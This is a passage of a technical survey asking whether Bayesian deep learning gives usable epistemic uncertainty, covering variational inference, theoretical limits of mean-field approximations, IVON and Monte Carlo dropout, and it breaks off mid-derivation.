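# Does Bayesian deep learning deliver usable epistemic uncertainty?

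## What a posterior over network weights is and what it should signal

Ordinary training searches for one good setting of a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers (often millions) that determine its output for a given input. Bayesian deep learning instead keeps a probability distribution over all possible settings, called the posterior, and averages their predictions. Practitioners want the posterior mostly because it can show what the training data leave unsettled. Where plausible settings give different predictions, a system can treat the spread as a warning. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace the framework to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. Researchers still disagree about whether the warning is good enough to act on, especially for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

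### An ordinary classifier far from its data

A classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The largest probability is the network's confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.825 on smoothed random noise, and 0.800 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

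Hein and colleagues also proved that in ReLU networks, a very common design, multiplying almost any input by a growing factor pushes the softmax confidence towards 1. ReLU units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) on each. Past some factor, the scaled input stays inside one region, where the gap between the top class score and the rest grows without limit. The theorem does not strictly cover images, because pixel values have a fixed range. But for the CIFAR-10 network, multiplying random noise by a median factor of 8.1 was enough for 99.9% confidence.

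A car that should fall back on another sensor, or a diagnostic program that should pass a scan to a doctor, needs some internal quantity that changes sharply on inputs like these. A program that defers only when its confidence is low will mostly keep answering if its confidence on house numbers is 0.8.

### From prior to posterior

The Bayesian diagnosis is that training has thrown information away. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and they need not agree on a house number. Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data, a list of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The **prior** $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights assumed before any data arrive, usually an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The **likelihood** $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed labels, which for independent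 examples is the product of the terms $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$. Bayes' rule combines them into the **posterior**:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

The posterior raises the probability of weight settings that gave high probability to the true labels and lowers the probability of the others. Dividing by $p(D)$, called the evidence, makes the total probability 1.

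Ordinary training is a special case. Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior under a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ gives

$$-\log p(w \mid D) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The sum is the standard classification loss, and the squared term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training with weight decay is therefore a search for the highest point of the posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Hein and colleagues used weight decay for all their networks, so they measured the overconfidence of a single point estimate.

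To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, the Bayesian recipe averages over every network, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw .$$

This is the **posterior predictive**, or Bayesian model average. In practice, one draws a limited number of weight settings from the posterior, or from a substitute for it, and averages their predicted probabilities with equal weight.

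### Measuring disagreement

An averaged prediction of 50/50 can come from two kinds of uncertainty, and anyone deciding whether to collect more data needs to know which. Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse (2020) illustrate the difference with dice in *Bayesian Neural Networks*. Someone briefly sees ten dice showing nine ones and a six before the dice disappear. The probability of that result is 0.000017% with fair dice and about 38% with dice loaded to land on one 90% of the time and on six otherwise. Uncertainty about how the dice are loaded is **epistemic**, and further observation reduces it. Someone who knew the loading exactly still could not predict the next throw with certainty, and that remaining uncertainty is **aleatoric**.

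For classifiers the usual way to separate them relies on entropy, $H = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]\Big] + I(y; w \mid x, D).$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the right parameters were known, hence its use for the aleatoric part. The other term is the mutual information between label and weights, or **disagreement** for short. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) glosses it as the reduction in label uncertainty that would come from knowing the weights, and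 traces the measure back to MacKay. Here are three pairs of networks, each facing a choice between two classes:

| Predictions of the two networks | Total entropy (bits) | Average individual entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

All three averages are 50/50. In the top row, each network gives one outcome a probability near 1, but the predicted outcomes differ, so finding out which network is right would greatly reduce the uncertainty. In the middle row, both networks predict 50/50, so finding out which is right would not reduce it.

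The bottom row shows a known weakness. Gillis and Trappenberg, following work by Wimmer and colleagues, object that the measure stays low when networks give spread-out predictions that really do differ. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Disagreement measures how much we would learn about this label by knowing the weights, and in the bottom row we would learn little. A direct distance between predictions is better for measuring how far apart the networks are, regardless of the label, and Gillis and Trappenberg review several such distances. The standard choice, mutual information, has some empirical support for recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three versions of the epistemic measure on networks trained on CIFAR-10, and mutual information did best, though the ranking can change with the type of shift.

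### Why the posterior is out of reach, and where error enters

The evidence integral has an exact solution for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, but not for a neural network, because the weights act through many nonlinear layers. Evaluating it on a grid is also infeasible. ResNet-18, a modest image network, has about 11.2 million weights, so even ten values per weight would require 10 to the power of 11.2 million evaluations. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) adds that the surface over the weights is non-convex, with many separate valleys and ridges, so describing one region gives little information about the rest.

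Sampling algorithms avoid computing $p(D)$, since the ratio of the posterior at two weight settings does not involve it. They still have to find the regions that hold most of the probability and move between them, and historically they often got stuck in improbable regions, according to *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026). The paper argues that this difficulty is largely past, and that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the training run that found it. It advocates for sampling, but acknowledges that current uses typically involve millions of parameters, far fewer than the billions in a large language model. Most practitioners have used methods that need less computation: a simple distribution fitted to the posterior, a Gaussian placed around the MAP estimate, units switched off at random during prediction, or a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained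 separately from different random starts.

Uncertainty estimates can be poor because the inference averages networks that don't represent the posterior. If an approximation covers only the area around one solution, its networks will tend to be similar and to agree on inputs where networks drawn from the full posterior would disagree. In principle, more computation or a better algorithm fixes this.

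The prior is another source. Chang (2021) points out in *Bayesian Neural Networks* that individual weights have no intuitive meaning, so nobody can say from experience what a sensible distribution over them looks like, and that the independent Gaussian is popular largely because it is mathematically convenient. Sommer and Rügamer defend it, arguing that Bayesian networks with this prior have performed very well in recent work. But good performance on test data is weaker evidence of useful epistemic uncertainty than it seems, because the likelihood dominates where training examples are plentiful, and a poor prior does harm mainly where there are none.

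Error can also come from the likelihood or the **model class**, the set of functions that the chosen architecture can represent. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) interprets the posterior as the probability that given weights match the true weights behind the data, which presupposes that such weights exist. In Charnock and colleagues' dice example, if somebody placed the dice by hand, a model of independent throws could become very certain about the loadings and still be wrong about how the data arose. More data make this worse in one respect, because the posterior concentrates and disagreement shrinks towards zero as the networks converge on the best available wrong answer. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current methods generally leave out this kind of bias, and so understate epistemic uncertainty and count part of it as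 noise in the data. Gillis and Trappenberg go further and call the division between epistemic uncertainty and noise a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as noise under one choice of input features and as ignorance under another.

A better sampler fixes inference error but not a bad prior or a wrong model class. Much of the argument in the field is over which of these three problems explains a method's poor results. Approximate methods alone cannot settle it, because their results reflect all three at once.

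### Four tests of usable uncertainty

For a doctor or a driver, a method's uncertainty estimates are usable to the extent that they pass practical tests, whatever their theoretical basis. A method can pass some of these tests and fail others.

**Calibration on ordinary test data** is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: among predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins,

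$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big| ,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a test accuracy of 91.1% and a mean confidence of 94.9%, so it was overconfident by almost four points even on familiar images. Calibration alone is a low bar: with ten equally common classes, a forecaster who always gives every class 10% is perfectly calibrated and useless. For that reason researchers usually add the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$ for the true label, which improves only when predictions are both honest and informative.

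**Calibration under covariate shift** applies the same measures after the inputs have changed but the relation of input to label has not. A standard benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, corrupts the CIFAR-10 test photographs at increasing levels of severity and keeps their labels. Accuracy will fall, and confidence should fall with it. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibration on ordinary data only weakly predicts behaviour under shift. This is unsurprising, since rescaling a network's confidence on held-out ordinary data can fix calibration on such data but adds no information about unfamiliar inputs.

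**Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection** tests whether inputs from a different source than the training data get higher uncertainty scores than ordinary inputs. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fairly high AUROC can still leave many OOD inputs undetected. When Hein and colleagues used plain confidence to tell SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.850, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the SVHN images.

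*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rejects using classifiers for this test at all. It argues that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels to assign, while detection is about whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. A cat-dog classifier, for example, may confidently label an airplane if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs, and the paper holds that Bayesian averaging and ensembles do not remove this mismatch. This is a good argument against treating AUROC as a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is a weaker reason to drop the test, because a system that must refer unfamiliar inputs to a human still fails if it confidently labels the airplane, and disagreement among networks is often the only signal available.

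The last test, and the closest to what users want, is whether the uncertainty leads to **better decisions**. In selective prediction, the system may decline to answer its most uncertain cases and is scored on its accuracy on the rest. In active learning, it chooses which examples people should label next and is scored on how quickly it improves. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran both tests, along with OOD detection, under common protocols in *probly*. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction but clearly worse than a deep ensemble, among other methods, at detecting images from very different sources. Testing only selective prediction might therefore have made the ensemble's extra networks seem hardly worth the computation.

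Epistemic uncertainty should be especially useful in active learning, since it is by definition the part of uncertainty that new labels can reduce. On two tabular datasets, however, no method in the comparison beat an ordinary network when the examples to label were those where its top two classes were nearly tied, and most did not even beat an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples. Total uncertainty consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty alone. On CIFAR-10 the ensembles did best, but mainly because they were stronger predictors to begin with. With randomly chosen examples, they already matched the single network using its best selection strategy. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be poor uncertainty estimates and not the principle itself, since a rule for choosing examples can be only as good as the estimate it uses.

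## Variational inference with independent Gaussian weights

Variational inference replaces the posterior, which nobody can compute, with a simple distribution that a computer can store and sample from. Training moves this distribution as close to the posterior as it can get. The most common choice gives every weight its own Gaussian, independent of all the others. This independence assumption is called **mean-field**.

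### Turning inference into optimisation

Let $q(w)$ be the simple distribution. With independent Gaussians it has two adjustable numbers per weight, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The usual measure of its distance from the posterior is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)\big],$$

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. We cannot evaluate it directly, because the posterior contains the unknown evidence $p(D)$. Substituting Bayes' rule, however, pulls the evidence out as a constant:

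$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the bracketed part lowers the last term by the same amount. The last term is never negative, so the bracketed part never exceeds $\log p(D)$. It is therefore called the **evidence lower bound**, or ELBO. Computing it requires only the likelihood, the prior and samples from $q$.

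The first part of the ELBO rewards fitting the data, and the KL term charges for departing from the prior. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the charge is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big).$$

The variational objective penalizes each weight by the KL divergence of its distribution from the prior. With a standard normal prior, the penalty is zero if the distribution matches the prior, 0.5 nats if its mean moves to 1, and about 1.8 nats if its standard deviation narrows to 0.1. Optimization therefore favors moving a weight away from the prior only if the expected log-likelihood rises by more than the penalty.

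Maximising the ELBO by gradient ascent raises a technical problem, because the expectation is over random draws from the very distribution being adjusted. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, solved it for network weights with an algorithm they called Bayes by Backprop. They built on a 2011 method by Alex Graves, made its gradient estimates unbiased and extended it to priors other than Gaussians. Each training step goes as follows:

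1. Draw a random number $\epsilon_j$ from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\sigma_j = \log(1 + e^{\rho_j})$ stays positive whatever value $\rho_j$ takes.
3. Run the network with these weights on a batch of data and compute the ordinary backpropagation gradient.
4. Use that gradient to update $\mu_j$, and the same gradient multiplied by $\epsilon_j$ and a scaling factor to update $\rho_j$, adding to each the small terms that come from the KL charge.

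Multiplying the gradient by $\epsilon_j$ lets the network learn which weights matter. Where the loss rises steeply on both sides of the mean, the gradient tends to have the same sign as $\epsilon_j$, so the product is positive on average and the standard deviation shrinks. Where the loss is flat, the product averages to about zero and the prior keeps the weight uncertain. The method doubles the number of parameters. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it classified about as well as dropout, a standard way to prevent overfitting.

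### What independence discards

A network's weights are far from independent under the true posterior. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, so a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this dependence. The KL divergence that variational inference minimises also penalises $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so $q$ becomes too narrow. If the posterior over two weights is Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the best independent fit has standard deviations of only about 0.31. A single Gaussian also tends to cover only one of the posterior's many peaks.

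Assuming independent weights is attractive because it requires only one variance per weight, while a full covariance matrix for the 11.2 million weights of ResNet-18 would have about 63 trillion distinct entries. David MacKay rejected this assumption for neural networks in 1992 because the weights are strongly correlated. But users need good predictions, and a poor approximation of the distribution over weights might still give a good distribution over functions.

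### The gap between two clusters

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that for shallow networks it does not. Their theorem covers regression with a fully connected network that has one hidden layer of ReLU units and independent Gaussians on all its weights and biases. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ and a point $r$ on the straight line between them, and suppose that one of two conditions holds:

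- the line passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$ are;
- the line runs parallel to one input axis and crosses the plane where that input is zero, and $r$ is closer to the plane than both $p$ and $q$ are.

Then the variance of the network's output $f$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

With a single input, the two conditions are the same. If the data form one cluster at $-1$ and another at $+1$, and the network has learned the function well at both, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then the variance anywhere in between is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.14. The network must therefore be almost as confident near zero, where there is no data, as it is at the clusters. The bound comes from the family of distributions alone, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove it.

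The proof starts from the output layer. Fix the hidden layer's weights, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. Because the output weights $w_i$ are independent, their variances simply add:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x) \mid \text{hidden layer}] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, and $b$ is the output bias. Each term in the sum is zero up to some point and then a rising parabola. Such curves are convex, and so is their sum, which means that between two points it cannot rise above the higher end. For the variance to climb in the gap and fall again at the data, some units would have to cancel others through negative covariance between their output weights, and independence rules that out. Randomness in the hidden layer adds a second contribution that is not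 convex, but Foong and colleagues bounded it tightly enough to obtain the inequality. They also proved a similar limit for Monte Carlo dropout.

Exact inference in linear regression also gives a convex variance, so a variance that fails to rise in a gap is not always a mistake. To find out what exact inference gives for these networks, Foong and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that is close to exact for small networks, and the Gaussian process that a network with exact inference becomes as its hidden layer grows infinitely wide. On two clusters of points in two dimensions, these two references were nearly indistinguishable and much more uncertain in the gap than at the data, while variational inference was equally confident in both places.

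The theorem is narrower than it may look. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) point out in *Liberty or Depth* that it depends on where the origin lies, so it guarantees nothing for clusters at 1 and 3. For a classifier, it constrains the individual scores but not the class decision. In many dimensions, it bounds the variance inside a box only by the sum of the variances at the corners, so with ten inputs the variance inside could be up to 1,024 times the corner average. However, Foong and colleagues found similar behaviour on lines between random points, where their theorem does not apply.

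### Whether depth repairs it

Farquhar and colleagues argue that deeper networks do not need correlated weights, because depth creates the correlations. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent random numbers, the products $ab$ and $ac$ are correlated whenever $b$ and $c$ have non-zero means, because both products contain $a$. In a network without nonlinear units, the layers multiply into a single matrix whose entries share factors in this way, and three layers of independent weights are enough for any two entries to be correlated. Farquhar and colleagues extend this result locally to networks with units that never output exactly zero. They expect it to hold for ordinary ReLU units but have not proved it.

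Both groups also proved that two hidden layers remove the limitation in principle. In Foong and colleagues' construction, one unit in the second hidden layer computes the desired mean and another computes the desired standard deviation. The output weight on the standard deviation unit has mean 0 and variance 1, so that unit adds the desired spread without changing the mean. Given enough width, the network can match any continuous mean and variance functions. Farquhar and colleagues proved a stronger version for the whole predictive distribution.

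Neither result shows that training will find such a solution. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may need enormous width and very small weight variances, both of which can lower the ELBO. Foong and colleagues trained networks of one to ten hidden layers on the two-cluster problem. Between the clusters, the exact standard deviation was often about ten times the variational one, and depth did not help. In another experiment, they started training from a deep network whose variance already rose correctly in the gap. Maximising the ELBO removed the rise even though the network could represent it, so the objective is at least partly responsible for the failure.

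The same group then tested the practical effect with active learning on a 14-input dataset about naval propulsion plants. Each method started with 5 labelled points and added 50 more one by one, always choosing the point it was most uncertain about. The table gives the resulting test errors, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Hidden layers | Exact inference (infinite width), chosen points | Exact inference, random points | Variational, chosen points | Variational, random points |
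|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With exact inference, choosing points by uncertainty cut the error by a factor of three or more. With variational inference, the same rule did much worse than random choice in shallow networks and only matched it at four layers. With one layer, the rule never picked a point from the clusters nearest the origin, which lie roughly between the others.

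Farquhar and colleagues reply that these problems are small, and that people use the method mainly for large classifiers. They sampled the posterior of networks with about 1,000 weights and fitted a Gaussian with correlations and one without to the same peak. The loss from dropping the correlations was large for shallow networks and nearly vanished with depth, although the sampler itself became less reliable in the deepest ReLU networks. On ImageNet they compared published results for independent and correlated Gaussians and judged them similar. Accuracy was about the same, but in two of the three pairs the independent version had roughly twice the expected calibration error (0.046 against 0.020, and 0.057 against 0.028).

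They also trained a three-layer network on one-dimensional data with a gap between clusters. Its uncertainty rose in the gap, though less than under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This was a single run at a temperature of 65, chosen from a range of 0.1 to 100, where 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule. It shows that a deep network of this kind can be more uncertain in a gap, but not that the unmodified ELBO produces this behavior. Nobody has an exact posterior to compare with for large classifiers, so the case for depth there rests on test performance, which reveals little about regions without data.

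### Very wide networks

Increasing a network's width causes a different failure. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved that for any fixed dataset, the predictions of the best independent-Gaussian approximation converge to those of the prior as the width $M$ of the layers grows. The result applies to fully connected networks of any depth with a Gaussian likelihood of constant noise and an odd activation function ($\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$), such as tanh. The exact posterior of the same network does learn from the data.

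The reason is a fixed budget and a rising price. The best approximation must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, so its KL charge cannot exceed what it gains in likelihood, and that gain has a ceiling that does not depend on width. Meanwhile, with an odd activation, the average output can move away from zero only if the means of the weights move in both the hidden and the output layer. For one hidden layer and $D_i$ inputs, the proof gives

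$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\big| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{M}}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{D_i}}\right)\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big).$$

As $M$ grows, the same budget allows a smaller change in the prediction. When Coker and colleagues fitted two observations, at $-1$ and $+1$, the average prediction of networks with more than about 1,000 units stayed within roughly 0.01 of zero. The uncertainty of such a network is also as high at the training data as anywhere else, so it can't be used to flag unfamiliar inputs.

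The guarantee is loose for practical networks. With one hidden layer, the width must be large compared with the square of the number of training examples. The guarantee also does not cover ReLU, for which Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset where the approximation does learn. Even so, in all their experiments, with both ReLU and tanh, the fit got worse as the networks got wider.

### Weakening the KL term

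Practitioners noticed the underfitting long before the theorem and remedied it by multiplying the KL term by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists published values of $\lambda$ from 1/2 down to 0.00001. Coker and colleagues suggest that this may work because it undoes the prior's excessive influence.

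Multiplying the KL term by $\lambda$ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the log-likelihood by $1/\lambda$, as if the training set contained $1/\lambda$ copies of every example. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a network trained on 50,000 images is fitted as though there were 50 million. This is a form of cooling, which the cold-posterior literature covers more fully. Some cooling can be justified because random crops and flips enlarge the effective dataset, and one group in the survey scaled the likelihood by 5 or 10 for this reason. A factor of 1,000 is much harder to defend this way.

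Anyone who uses a small $\lambda$ can no longer claim that the spread of $q$ approximates the beliefs of a Bayesian with the stated prior. A small $\lambda$ acts like adding copies of the training data, which narrows $q$ and tends to reduce disagreement between sampled networks everywhere, including on inputs far from the data.

### IVON and the modern record

For years the method also had trouble with sheer scale, because sampling the weights makes the gradients noisy. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, made it practical with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which still uses independent Gaussians. At each step it samples the weights, computes the ordinary gradient and multiplies it by $(w_j - \mu_j)/\sigma_j^2$. The average of this product estimates the curvature of the loss, by the same logic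 as the multiplication by $\epsilon_j$ in Bayes by Backprop. IVON keeps a running average $h_j$ of the curvature, divides its steps by it, and sets

$$\sigma_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h_j + \delta)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight-decay setting, which plays the part of the prior. Sharply curved directions get small standard deviations. With $N$ in this place the KL term keeps its full weight, and Shen and colleagues departed from that setting only when fine-tuning on small datasets.

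Training with IVON takes almost the same amount of compute as training with Adam, the standard optimiser family for large networks. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. On GPT-2 models trained from scratch, IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6 against 13.0 for AdamW at 773 million parameters, 14.1 against 14.5 at 355 million, and 17.9 against 18.1 at 125 million. The image results are reported separately for two uses of the same trained distribution, a single network at the mean weights and an average over 64 sampled networks.

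| Task and method | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50: AdamW | 75.2 | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50: plain gradient descent (SGD) | 76.6 | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50: IVON, mean weights | 77.3 | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50: IVON, 64 samples | 77.5 | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: SGD | 74.5 | 1.083 | 0.113 |
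| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: IVON, mean weights | 74.5 | 1.284 | 0.152 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: IVON, 64 samples | 75.1 | 0.912 | 0.021 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the mean network was worse calibrated than a network trained in the ordinary way, but averaging predictions over 64 sampled networks cut the calibration error from 0.152 to 0.021. The learned spread is therefore informative, though using it requires 64 runs of the network per prediction. These results contradict the old view that variational inference must sacrifice accuracy for uncertainty. But all these figures come from ordinary test data, so they do not show whether the variance rises where training data are missing.

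Independent-Gaussian variational inference does less well in comparisons with sampling. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue for sampling, report that it predicted better on a small airfoil regression task, even when variational inference had at least as much computing time. They also cite an experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in which sampling beat variational inference on accuracy and log-likelihood.

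The two researchers also co-wrote *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026), which tested IVON on inputs outside the training range. The networks had 1.5 to 9 million parameters and were pretrained on synthetic tables of up to 1,024 rows, so that they could label the rows of a new table without further training. On real tables of 1,000 rows, averaging 64 IVON samples improved the log-likelihood over the mean network by 2.5% for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. On tables of 10,000 rows, the measured changes were slightly negative at every model size. Deep ensembles gained 1.7 to 3.1% over their average member at 1,000 rows and 1.8 to 2.8% at 10,000. Sampling started from the ensemble's members added at most another 0.42%, so the advantage came mainly from training several networks separately. Hülskamp and colleagues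 attribute the difference to IVON drawing all its samples from the neighbourhood of one solution, while ensemble members reach different ones.

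## Monte Carlo dropout

Many networks are already trained with **dropout**, a source of randomness that requires no extra training. For every training example, dropout switches off each unit at random, often with probability 0.5, and divides the output of the remaining units by the keep probability to keep the average signal the same. It is meant to reduce overfitting by stopping units from relying on particular partners. After training, engineers normally turn dropout off and use the whole network.

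Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on at prediction time. The same input goes through the network many times, each time with a new random dropout mask. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variation is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the average. The method works on any network already trained with dropout, without retraining, and the passes can run in parallel.

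### The variational argument

Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. A network with a random mask is therefore a network with random weights. For each unit, the vector of outgoing weights equals some learned vector $m$ with keep probability $k$, and equals zero otherwise. Call this distribution $q$. The claim is that ordinary dropout training already fits $q$ to the posterior by maximising the evidence lower bound of variational inference. Gal and Ghahramani derive it as follows:

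1. Drawing one mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the bound's expected log-likelihood, and this estimate is the usual dropout loss.
2. The KL charge, taken literally, is infinite, because $q$ puts all its probability on two points while a Gaussian prior spreads its probability continuously. Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$.
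3. For wide layers and small $\sigma$, the charge is then approximately $\tfrac{k}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$ plus terms that do not depend on $m$. The squared term is weight decay.
4. With $\sigma$ as small as $10^{-33}$, the noise around the two points is too small to matter on a computer, and sampling from $q$ is the same as applying a mask.

The argument requires a Gaussian prior, wide layers, and dropout before every layer of weights, including the first. It also relates the weight decay $\lambda$ to the other quantities by $\tau = k l^2 / 2N\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $l$ is the prior length-scale (smaller for functions that vary more quickly), and $1/\tau$ is the variance of the noise in the data. Common practice departs from these conditions. Gal and Ghahramani's own digit classifier used dropout only before the last layer of weights, so the weights in every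 earlier layer were point estimates.

Nothing in the derivation guarantees that $q$ is close to the posterior, since maximising the bound finds only the best member of the chosen family. But the dropout loss does give the spread some meaning. For squared error, the expected loss at a training point is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))^2\big] = \big(y - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(x)],$$

so training penalises variation between masks at the training inputs and leaves it unpenalised elsewhere. One can reasonably hope that the masks will disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

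### First results

Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout by training networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolating beyond the data. With dropout off, a ReLU network confidently predicted a value that made no sense. With dropout on, its average prediction was just as wrong, but the spread of predictions grew with distance from the data. In a tanh network the spread stayed bounded, and the plot had to show eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible. How much the spread grows far from the data therefore depends heavily on the activation function.

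On all ten regression datasets tested, dropout had a better test log-likelihood than an early form of variational inference and probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method. It also had the lowest error, or tied for it, on nine of the ten. On the Boston housing data, its log-likelihood was −2.46, against −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation. The same network without dropout still reached −2.59, because most of the predicted variance comes from a noise level tuned on validation data, so dropout itself added only a modest improvement. The test points were random splits of the same data, so these results don't measure performance on unfamiliar inputs.

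In a simulated navigation task, an agent chose each action using one random dropout mask, so its uncertainty drove its exploration. It reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by occasionally acting at random took 175 batches. This kind of exploration should decrease as the agent gathers evidence, but the main objection to dropout is that the spread of its predictions does not necessarily shrink with more evidence.

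### Spread and the amount of data

Ian Osband first raised the objection in 2016. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer formalised it in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with a lemma showing that copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This follows because the dropout loss is an average over the data plus a regulariser, and duplicating the data does not change the average. An exact posterior would narrow, because repeated observations count as more evidence.

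A model with a single weight makes the problem concrete. Let the true slope be 2, let every input equal 1, and keep the weight $\theta$ with probability 0.5. Because of the rescaling, the model predicts $2\theta$ on half the passes and 0 on the other half. Ignoring label noise, which adds only a constant, the expected squared error per point is

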